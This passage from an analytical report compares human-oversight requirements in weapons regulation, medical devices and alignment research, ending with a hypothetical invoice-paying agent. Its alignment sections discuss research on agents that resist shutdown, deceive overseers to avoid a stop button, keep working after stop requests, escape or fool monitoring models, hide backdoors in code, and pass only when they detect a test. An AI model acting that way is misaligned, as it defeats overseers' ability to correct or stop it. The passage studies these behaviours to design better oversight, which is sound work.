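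(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

So even if all 15 nurses in a test stop the pump, the company cannot rule out that 18% of nurses would fail to do so. The company would need 59 participants without a failure to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The test is also likely to miss rare errors. A test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of showing at least one failure if one nurse in ten would fail, but only a 14% chance if one in a hundred would.

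FDA's answer to this objection is that the test is meant to find the part of the interface that causes errors so that the company can fix it, not to estimate failure rates or apply a numerical pass mark. FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use software and then looked at how many of its known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% of the problems on average and never less than 90%. The worst sample of five found 55%.

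A hypothetical case in the guidance shows how this is supposed to work. Three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, these three and two others who made no error say the options on the screen confused them. The company could not have learned this from the failure rate alone, and it uses what they said to redesign the screen. When it tests again, nobody makes the mistake.

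The second test is harder to interpret. FDA doesn't give the number of participants, but suppose each test had 15 and the old screen's true failure rate was 20%. If the redesign had no effect, the chance of seeing no failures in the second test would be only about 4%, so the screen has very probably improved. But if the redesign only halved the failure rate to 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would still be about one in five.

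FDA's answer works well for confusing screens, because a few people can reveal what is confusing and a designer can fix it. It is less convincing for an overseer who has watched an agent work correctly for three months and has stopped paying attention. An afternoon's test with 15 alert volunteers would probably not show this problem, and there may be no design flaw to fix. Claiming that overseers catch 95% of an agent's errors also requires estimating a rate, which takes a much larger test. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers was large enough to estimate the share who refused a dangerous command to within about two percentage points.

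### Devices that adjust treatment themselves

Some devices measure a patient and change the treatment without waiting for anyone. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes them as systems of sensors, control algorithms and actuators. The sensor measures the patient, the algorithm works out an adjustment, and the actuator makes it by delivering or removing something such as a drug, a gas or heat. The sensor then measures the result, which closes the loop. Examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen based on the patient's blood oxygen, and systems that adjust a drug to hold blood pressure steady. An ordinary pump that runs at the rate a nurse has set is not closed-loop. FDA cites Edition 1.2 (July 2020) of IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing the controllers.

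These are the medical devices closest to AI agents, since they take many small actions in a row while a person at most supervises. FDA expects them to reduce both workload and dosing errors. It also warns that taking the clinician out of routine decisions creates new hazards, including flawed algorithms, machines whose workings the user cannot see, and automation bias. A related hazard is complacency, which FDA, as quoted by RegDesk, describes as monitoring a technology less often or less vigilantly because one trusts it more.

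Automated insulin dosing is the most familiar example. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower the glucose in their blood. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can make the patient unconscious within hours or less. Too little is also dangerous, but the harm usually develops more slowly. The overseer is usually the patient or a parent, who may well be asleep.

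The designer has to decide what the device does when it can no longer work properly. RegDesk quotes the FDA's definition of a fallback mode, which is the state a closed-loop device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For instance, a pump that loses its glucose readings could return to a steady rate that the patient and doctor programmed beforehand.

The patient must then take over, and a tester can check this handover fairly easily. The tester disconnects the sensor without warning, measures how long the pump takes to enter fallback mode and alert the patient, and then asks the patient what the pump is delivering and what they need to do. A patient who thinks the algorithm is still controlling the pump has not taken over, even if they have acknowledged the alert.

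Switching the device off is not always a safe fallback. According to the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *MiniMed 630G System*, this insulin pump can suspend delivery for at most two hours when the sensor reading falls below a preset threshold. Suspending insulin protects a patient whose glucose is low, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who goes without it for long enough becomes seriously ill. Similarly, requiring only that "the agent shall stop on command" is not enough if the agent may be halfway through moving a database, because stopping there could cause harm.

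### Accuracy rules for glucose sensors

A fallback mode only helps with faults that the device detects. If the sensor shows 200 milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL) when the true value is 60, the algorithm keeps running and may order more insulin for a patient who already has too much. The patient, who reads the same sensor, sees nothing wrong either.

US law therefore sets numerical limits on the sensor's errors. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added them to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1355. The rule covers sensors that can feed their readings to other devices, including automated insulin systems. The company has to run a clinical study and compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. In adults, the following shares of readings must fall within a narrow and a wide margin of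 the laboratory value:

| Sensor reading | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Whole range | Over 87% within 20% | No requirement |

The rule allows no reading below 70 when the laboratory value is above 180, or above 180 when the laboratory value is below 70. It also limits errors of direction. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse. Such an error is dangerous because the algorithm might add insulin while the patient's glucose is dropping.

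A device's study results have to exceed these percentages, because the company must show that the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is above the threshold. This makes it hard to pass a small study by luck. If the readings were independent, a study with 100 of them would need 93 within the 20% margin to show that the true share is over 87%, and a study with 1,000 would need 888. Readings from the same sensor tend to err together, so a real study needs more of its readings within the margin.

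These limits on the sensor can be checked, but the same regulation's requirements on people are much looser. The company must run a usability study showing that the intended user can use the device safely and get the expected accuracy, but the regulation sets no number of participants or pass rate. If the 87% standard applied to people, a perfect result from 15 participants would not meet it, because that result only shows that at least about 82% of users would succeed. Meeting the standard would take 22 participants with no failures.

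There are some good reasons for the difference. A sensor can produce thousands of readings in a study, while each nurse or patient takes hours to recruit, train and observe. People also vary more than sensors from the same factory. But as a result, regulators know the sensor's reliability far more exactly than that of the person who is supposed to notice when it goes wrong.

Some of the rule's vaguer parts would also suit AI agents. The sensor may not leave "clinically significant gaps" in its data that would stop a connected device from working as intended. The labelling must report how often gaps occur and how long they last, along with the rates of true, false, missed and correct alerts. The rule sets no thresholds for the alerts, but buyers can still compare products. Few sellers of AI agents publish similar information about their products' warnings.

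### Ranking alarms by the time left to act

Alarms prompt a person to respond to what the machine measures. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, ranks them as high, medium or low priority. The ranking depends on how severe the harm would be if nobody responded, from discomfort to death, and how soon it would begin.

The standard classifies how quickly harm could develop by whether someone would usually have time to correct the problem by hand. "Immediate" harm can develop too quickly for that, "prompt" harm usually leaves enough time, and "delayed" harm takes longer still. A problem that could cause reversible injury gets high priority if the harm is immediate, medium if it is prompt and low if it is delayed. Minor discomfort that develops slowly may not need an alarm signal.

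The time category is more useful than the final priority for writing human control requirements. A problem that could kill the patient gets high priority whether the harm is immediate or prompt. A nurse who hears the alarm can usually prevent the death if the harm is prompt, but will probably arrive too late if it is immediate, so the device itself has to act, as a pump does when it suspends insulin. A specification for an AI agent could sort the agent's alerts the same way, and an alert in the "immediate" category would not count as a means of control.

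Users may not respond even to a correctly ranked alarm. In FDA's hypothetical test results, one user ignored a genuine overheating warning because the device had given repeated false alarms. Another meant to pause an alarm but confused two controls, one of them marked "silence", and switched the alarm off permanently. FDA suggests following IEC 60601-1-8 and dropping the word "silence", which has meant different things on different equipment. It also suggests that the device ask for confirmation before permanently switching off an alarm. In both cases the device's log would show that the alarm had sounded, so only a test with users would have found the problem.

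### Can the clinician check the recommendation?

Other medical software only gives advice, such as a ranked list of drugs for a particular patient. US law exempts this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information of the kind found in records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than replace it. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

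In effect, the fourth criterion lets a company offer human oversight in place of some of the evidence FDA would otherwise want about the software. Software that fails the criterion remains a device, subject to the rules for devices, but it isn't banned.

To meet the criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended user and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind the method and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should point out any missing or unexpected data. FDA also wants the most important information to come first, since a clinician can't review the basis for a recommendation if it is buried in detail.

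Two of its examples are almost the same product. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs, using the patient's diagnosis and a database of clinical studies. The clinician can read the full reports and see how strong each study is and which studies best match the patient, so the program meets the criterion. The other program ranks treatments for depression from a similar database. It doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match the patient, so it fails. Two competent reviewers with a list of the required disclosures would probably reach the same verdict on both.

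However, they would be checking whether clinicians *can* review the basis for a recommendation, not whether clinicians do. The adopted Geneva report has the same weakness where it requires only that people "can" understand a weapon's effects. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion, but it does not set a test in which clinicians have to spot a wrong recommendation.

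FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. FDA also says that urgency worsens automation bias, which may lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice came. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's records and raises an alarm therefore remains a device, even if it clearly explains the basis for the alarm.

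The 2026 revision moved this rule without really changing it. The 2022 version dealt with time-critical decisions under the third criterion, on supporting professionals. In January 2026 FDA deleted that passage and put the exclusion under the fourth criterion. Many readers concluded that urgent software was now exempt. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls this a mistake, because FDA's examples still treat such software as a device. National Law Review noticed that the 6 January version still contained some of the old wording, possibly by oversight, and FDA corrected this in a new version on 29 January.

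The exclusion of urgent advice makes more sense in its new place for anyone interested in human control. Nobody has time to check urgent advice, and that is now the stated reason for excluding it.

FDA also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This seems sensible, because adding bad options would not give the clinician more control.

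The revision still doesn't define "time-critical". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that questions about the term had been open since 2022. The revision's examples give only rough limits. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can escape enforcement. A company whose product predicts what will happen next week has to guess how the FDA will treat it.

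A checkable version would compare how long clinicians need to review the basis of a recommendation with how long they have. This would also catch a kind of time pressure that FDA's examples leave out. A doctor who sees 40 patients in a four-hour clinic has six minutes for each. If properly reviewing the basis of a recommendation takes eight minutes, she won't do it, even though none of her decisions is urgent.

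## How alignment research defines oversight and correctability

An AI system can malfunction like any device, but it may also affect whether its own oversight works. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, deals with this further problem. An agent that writes its own progress reports shapes what the overseer knows, and an agent with access to the company's servers may be able to disable the stop command. By contrast, the way an insulin pump works doesn't depend on whether the patient is about to switch it off, so regulators can test the pump and the patient more or less separately.

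An agent that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't complete the task once it is stopped. It can have this reason without malice or fear of death. In some experiments, AI models have resisted shutdown.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, a corrigible system must:

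- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage
- preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which must be corrigible too

The paper then describes attempts to design an agent that meets a simpler version of these conditions for a single shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button. It must not prevent or cause a press, and any agents it builds must also obey the button. Otherwise, it should do its normal job.

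It is hard to make an agent that maximises a numerical score accept shutdown without giving it a reason to influence whether the overseer presses the shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its task and 4 points from shutting down when the button is pressed, and the chance of a press is 50%. On average it expects 7 points. If it can prevent the press by deceiving the overseer, and doing so lowers its score by one point, it ends up with 9 points, so it does better by deceiving. Raising the reward for shutting down to 16 gives the agent a reason to cause a press instead. It now expects 13 points on average, but it gets 16 if it alarms the overseer into pressing the button.

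Soares and colleagues show that an obvious repair also fails. The repair keeps the two outcomes equal by giving the agent, after a press, exactly the reward it would have expected without one. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5 points if it only watches the toss. The agent could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected reward without a press is 10 points, and the correction gives the agent 10 points for tails as well. The same correction also leaves the agent unwilling to give up any reward to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button.

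"Corrigibility" (2015) argues that penalising deception is not enough. The penalty leaves the agent's incentive in place, so the agent gains by finding ways to influence people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper concludes that the shutdown problem was still unsolved.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward score can meet all the shutdown conditions across a broad class of settings, and replaces the single score with five ranked objectives. In order of priority, they are to wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid actions that are hard to reverse, and do the task. In a one-round game, an agent that perfectly follows this ranking meets the conditions that apply. If the agent has learned the objectives only approximately, Nayebi can still put an upper limit on the chance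 of a violation.

The drawback is that the ideal agent asks for approval whenever it can, so people must approve every action, which causes fatigue. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall also assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action would be expected to do more harm than good. Anthropic's testers fell far short of this standard, since most of them let a planted dangerous command through.

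The idea of vigilance comes from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). Their definition of "shutdown instructability" requires both a human who requests a shutdown when one is needed and an agent that obeys. They also note that an agent could satisfy this definition by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant human has no reason to request a shutdown that would do too much damage. A company can check for this fairly directly by switching the agent off for a day and seeing whether its staff can still do the work.

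### Safe interruptibility

Interruptions can also change what an agent learns to do, even when nobody intends this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It would be worse if the robot learned to avoid interruptions by disabling its shutdown button.

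Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent values each action by assuming that it will make the best available choice next, even if a person forces it to do something else. Interruptions therefore don't distort what it learns. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually took next, even if it was forced, so interruptions bias what the agent learns unless the rule is changed slightly.

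The definition is precise, but no trial can confirm that the robot meets it, because it describes what happens after unlimited learning. An engineer has to check the learning rule and the proof's assumptions instead. One assumption is that the agent sometimes ignores the button while it is learning, so that interruptions don't keep it from exploring. The chance of ignoring a press shrinks towards zero, but slowly. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, with the largest constant it allows, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A smaller constant lowers that figure, but either rate would hardly be acceptable for an emergency stop unless there were also a separate stop that always works.

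Safe interruptibility covers much less than corrigibility. It removes an incentive that interruptions would otherwise create, but it doesn't require the agent to be honest or to repair a broken button. It also applies only to the kinds of interruption that the agent's designers specified.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has an incentive not to disable its off switch. The agent in the model tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

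Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and the agent doesn't. The agent's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring has the highest value because the human stops the agent only when the action is harmful, so deferring never prevents a useful action.

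Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the agent serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

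The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the human must be for deferring to beat acting. If the agent thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, deferring is better only while the human's error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*, the agent's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous in this model even if the agent's intentions are perfect.

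Real overseers make the two kinds of error at different rates. One might approve every good action but, like Anthropic's testers, stop only 13.6% of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10, or about 2.5, which is still more than the 2 the agent gets without asking. The agent therefore has an incentive to ask, but even if it always asks permission, control over it may be little more than nominal, because the overseer lets through about six in seven harmful actions.

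An agent that is very unsure what the human wants is bad at choosing what to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that its choices get worse as the number of possible actions grows. They also assumed a single decision in which the human's choice is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. An agent with other sources might disable the off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

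Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues worked out the agent's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on five statistics. Nayebi describes a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that when each side sees only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make the agent less inclined to defer to her. Better displays for the overseer are therefore still worth having, but they don't guarantee a more deferential agent.

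Researchers dispute whether uncertainty is enough to make an agent accept correction. Soares and colleagues had already imagined an agent that is unsure what satisfies people but certain that its job is to maximise their inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. In the off-switch game, the agent treats a press of the button as evidence that its plan is bad for the human. The drugging agent does not, because its designers wrongly specified what counts as evidence. The game's result therefore holds only if the designers specify this correctly, which a tester can't easily check.

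### Scalable oversight

All of this assumes that the overseer can tell a good action from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight, roughly, as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than the supervisor at most of the skills a task needs. The paper also reports an early experiment in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or people without it.

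In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. They used the win rates to give each model an Elo rating for each role. In this rating system, also used in chess, a 400-point advantage corresponds to winning odds of ten to one. They then related these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers.

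| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminates other players while hiding its role | Works out who is doing it and votes them out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Flags the program as suspicious | 10.0% |
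| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

These rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check must succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the rates from their fitted curves, using the number of checks that worked best, rather than observing such chains directly. The rates fall further as the capability gap grows.

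Oversight by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this was the highest success rate of the four games, but the comparison is misleading because a player who acts at random in the other three almost never wins.

The exact percentages shouldn't go into a specification, because the researchers instructed the models to behave deceptively, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and the escapes were only simulated. The study design is more useful because it measures how often oversight succeeds at a stated gap in ability between overseer and agent. Testing an overseer against a weak agent shows little about how well it will oversee the agent after the next upgrade.

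People may do better as judges than these models did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

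The gain for human judges is encouraging, but their accuracy started below 50%, partly because Carro and colleagues designed the study so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. After the debate, the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. The best method for groups, a weighted vote, reached 65.3% accuracy. An overseer who has to approve a payment or a medical decision would need to be right much more often.

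*ReplayRCA* (2026) comes closer to what a specification needs, because it scores AI supervisors on whether they limit the damage while an agent is still working. Over 87 runs, the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 points of damage on the study's scale. The study also counted false alarms, and the worst supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, intervened in eight of the 25 runs that were going well. A supervisor can prevent more damage simply by stopping every run, so a requirement needs to cover both damage prevented and false alarms.

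Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production, and no literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output.

### Testing whether an agent stops when told

Accepting shutdown is the easiest condition of corrigibility to test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. They tested seven models on 150 coding and command-line tasks, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 trials. The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process. The agent could check whether a request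 carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

Across all the models, the agents failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on the first set of tasks, 1.4% on the second and 3.6% on the third. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets. Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open model, failed to stop in 0.9% of trials on the first set but 11.7% on the third, so passing on one kind of work doesn't mean an agent will pass on another.

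Several details of the study would improve a requirement:

- **Count continued work as a failure.** On the two benchmark sets, most agents that failed to stop didn't refuse or ask for a delay. They just issued the next command, so a log of refusals would have missed them.
- **Vary the wording.** One model, Kimi K3, responded to the budget notice with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".
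- **Let the agent verify the request.** In trials without signatures, Qwen's failure rate on the third set rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's went from zero to 23%.
- **Test forged requests as well.** When the researchers hid a stop request in a file the agent was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 times out of 32 and Qwen never did. Without a way to check signatures, the agents that stopped most reliably were also the easiest for an outsider to stop.

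Verification doesn't solve everything, since some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, often to finish the task.

A large number of trials can also make a result look more precise than it is. Four of the models never failed in 3,000 trials each on recordings of real developers' sessions. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 50 sessions, and trials from the same session may well have the same outcome. If each session counts as a single trial, the upper limit is about 6%.

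In these trials the model chose whether to stop or carry on, but no real process shut down. For a real agent, the checker should also confirm that the program has ended and that nothing it started is still running.

### What no finite test settles

The other conditions of corrigibility can be tested in part. The following tests are suggestions for a checker with a copy of the agent in an isolated environment.

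| Condition | A possible test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Send genuine stop requests at random moments and count how often work continues | What the agent does when it is sure nobody is testing it |
| Don't manipulate or deceive | Plant a mistake that would lead the overseer to stop the agent, then compare the agent's report with the logs | Influence through true but selective statements |
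| Keep safety measures working | Break the logging or the stop channel and see whether the agent reports it | Safety measures the checker didn't think of breaking |
| Pass these traits on | Have the agent delegate to other agents, send one stop request and see whether all of them stop | Agents it might create for other tasks |

More trials would narrow some of these gaps, but not the one in the first row. An agent that always obeys and an agent that obeys only when it detects a test will produce identical results over any number of trials if the second agent detects every test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves more generally that a finite set of tests can't distinguish an agent from others that would also pass but may behave differently elsewhere. To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly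 when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the signal was only implicit.

Testing is still useful despite the proof, because a single failure shows that the agent isn't reliably obedient, and a pass is evidence about conditions like those of the test. Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two AI models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The ordinary benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. The recordings of real developers scored 0.79 with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of genuine use. But the agent under test may notice things that these outside judges don't. Santos-Grueiro argues that closing the gap requires evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. The model's visible reasoning provides some of this evidence, but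 only if it reflects what drives the model's actions.

Manipulation is even harder to test, because an agent that successfully manipulates its operator never receives a stop request it could disobey. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that persuades its operator never to ask for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their trials.

Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other computer program eventually finishes running, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can predict this for all programs. Nayebi shows that the question becomes tractable when it covers only a fixed number of steps. "The agent stops on request at any point in its first 1,000 actions" is therefore a better requirement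 than "the agent will never resist correction," because a checker can at least begin to test it. The answer still holds only for the environment the checker specified.

A specification can avoid part of the problem by not relying on the agent's cooperation. If a system that the agent cannot reach carries out the stop command by cutting off the agent's access, the checker can test that system like any other equipment, whatever the agent is disposed to do. The agent can still influence the person who decides whether to issue the command, especially if that person knows only what the agent reports.

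## Sorting the definitions by whether they can be measured

Arms control, medical device regulation and alignment research each cover part of what an overseer needs. The table compares their requirements on eight properties.

| Property | Arms control | Medical devices | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" | Alarms ranked by how soon harm begins | The agent stops whenever asked; little on how long the overseer has |
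| Information | Adequate information about the target, context and likely effects | Clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation | The agent does not deceive or manipulate the overseer |
| Scope | Limits on targets, area and duration | Stated users, patients and settings | Little, apart from proofs that cover a fixed number of steps |
| Reversibility | Almost nothing | A fallback mode after a fault; little on undoing treatment | A preference for actions that are easy to reverse |
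| Overseer's competence | Training and realistic simulations | Trials in which typical users carry out every critical task | Measured error rates of human and AI judges |
| Machine's predictability | People can anticipate its effects | Numerical limits on sensor errors | The agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it |
| Responsibility | A responsible chain of command | The manufacturer has to produce evidence of safety | Almost nothing |
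| Moral judgement | A human legal assessment and "due regard" for ethics | Benefits weighed against harm | Mostly an assumption that the overseer can tell good actions from bad |

In all three fields, the overseer is meant to know what the machine is doing and be able to stop it. The fields differ mainly in what they leave out. Arms control has little on undoing an action because nobody can undo a strike, so its limits have to work beforehand. Many of an office agent's actions can be undone for a while, so anyone adapting the Geneva measures for such an agent has to add reversibility. Medical rules barely cover moral judgement, since people rarely dispute that an overdose is bad. Alignment research mostly leaves out the organisation around the overseer, as in the off-switch game, where the human has no manager, night shift or other work.

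The fields also use the same words for different things. In a closed-loop medical device, "control" means that an algorithm controls the patient's glucose or blood pressure, while in the Geneva weapons talks it means that people control the weapon and its effects. A weapon is "predictable" if its users can foresee what it will strike. A glucose sensor is predictable if its errors stay within known limits, even though nobody can foresee a particular error. For an alignment researcher, an agent that passes every test may still be unpredictable, because it may have recognised that it was being tested.

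Even within arms control, there is no agreed term for human control of LAWS. Boardman and McNeish list examples of the terms in use, with five adjectives (from "meaningful" to "sufficient") and nine nouns (from "participation" to "agency") that can be combined into 45 phrases.

People who use AI agents have the same problem. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares 698 discussion threads from the first eight days of two Reddit communities, one about OpenClaw, a framework for running agents on one's own equipment, and the other about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Both communities discussed human control, but Shi and DiFranzo interpret OpenClaw users as meaning permissions, limits and ways to roll back mistakes, and the Moltbook community as caring more about whether to trust an agent's posts and who answers for them. The statistics clearly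 show that the two communities talked about different things, but they fit the interpretation of Moltbook poorly, because the topic model classified 79% of that community's discussion as reliability and execution risk.

### An invented invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers. Each agent reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and delivery notes, and sends 60 payment orders an hour to the bank. The company can cancel any order within 10 minutes of sending it. After that, it can recover the money only if the supplier agrees to return it.

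One overseer watches five of these agents. She can read their logs, cancel an order or halt an agent. Most orders are correct, so she spends most of her day looking at payments that require no action.

### Four questions for each requirement

A team can sort any proposed requirement by asking four questions:

1. **Can the property be stated without "appropriate" or "meaningful"?** "Sufficient", "adequate" and "timely" have to go too. If nobody can agree on a replacement, the property is left to judgement.
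2. **Is there an observable quantity?** If the quantity is the property itself, the property is directly measurable. If it only stands in for the property, it is a proxy. If there is no such quantity, the property is again left to judgement.
3. **Can a threshold be justified by harm?** If not, the team can still report the measurement, but any pass mark is a management decision that needs a name beside it.
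4. **Could a system pass while control is only nominal?** If so, the team has to change the test or add another one.

The team can make the requirement "the overseer has sufficient time to cancel a wrong payment" measurable by replacing "sufficient" with a number. They can measure the minutes from the order to its cancellation and set the limit at 10, because the overseer can't cancel a wrong payment after the bank's deadline. The test also has to make her find the wrong payment herself. If the tester tells her which one it is, she only has to click a button, and she could pass without being able to find an error.

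"The agent treats suppliers fairly" is harder to measure. The team could replace it with "the agent pays small suppliers as quickly as large ones" and count the days to payment. But the team would then be deciding that fairness means equal payment times, and an agent that pays every supplier three months late would meet the requirement.

Here are the results for all eight properties, with the invoice agent as the example:

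| Property | What a tester can observe | Basis for a threshold | How control could still be nominal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes from a wrong order to its cancellation | The money is gone after 10 minutes | The overseer is quick but misses most errors | Direct |
| Information | Share of questions about pending orders she answers correctly | Losses that wrong answers would cause | She repeats the agent's report, which is wrong | Proxy |
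| Scope | Number and value of orders sent unattended | The most the company can afford to lose | The limit is too high to matter | Direct |
| Reversibility | Share of the money recovered, and the cost | The loss that remains | Nobody finds out which payments to reverse | Direct |
| Overseer's competence | Share of planted errors she stops | Losses from the errors she misses | She looks harder because she knows it is a test | Proxy |
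| Machine's predictability | Share of unusual invoices the agent handles as she predicted | Losses from surprises | The test invoices are too easy | Proxy |
| Responsibility | Share of sampled orders traced to someone who could have stopped them | None in the harm itself; the company has to choose | That person had the authority but not the time | Proxy |
| Moral judgement | Only whether a review took place | None | A manager signs every policy unread | Judgement |

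The three directly measurable properties concern money, time and records. They aren't enough on their own, as the fourth column shows. An agent can have a long cancellation period and a low spending limit while its overseer ignores it.

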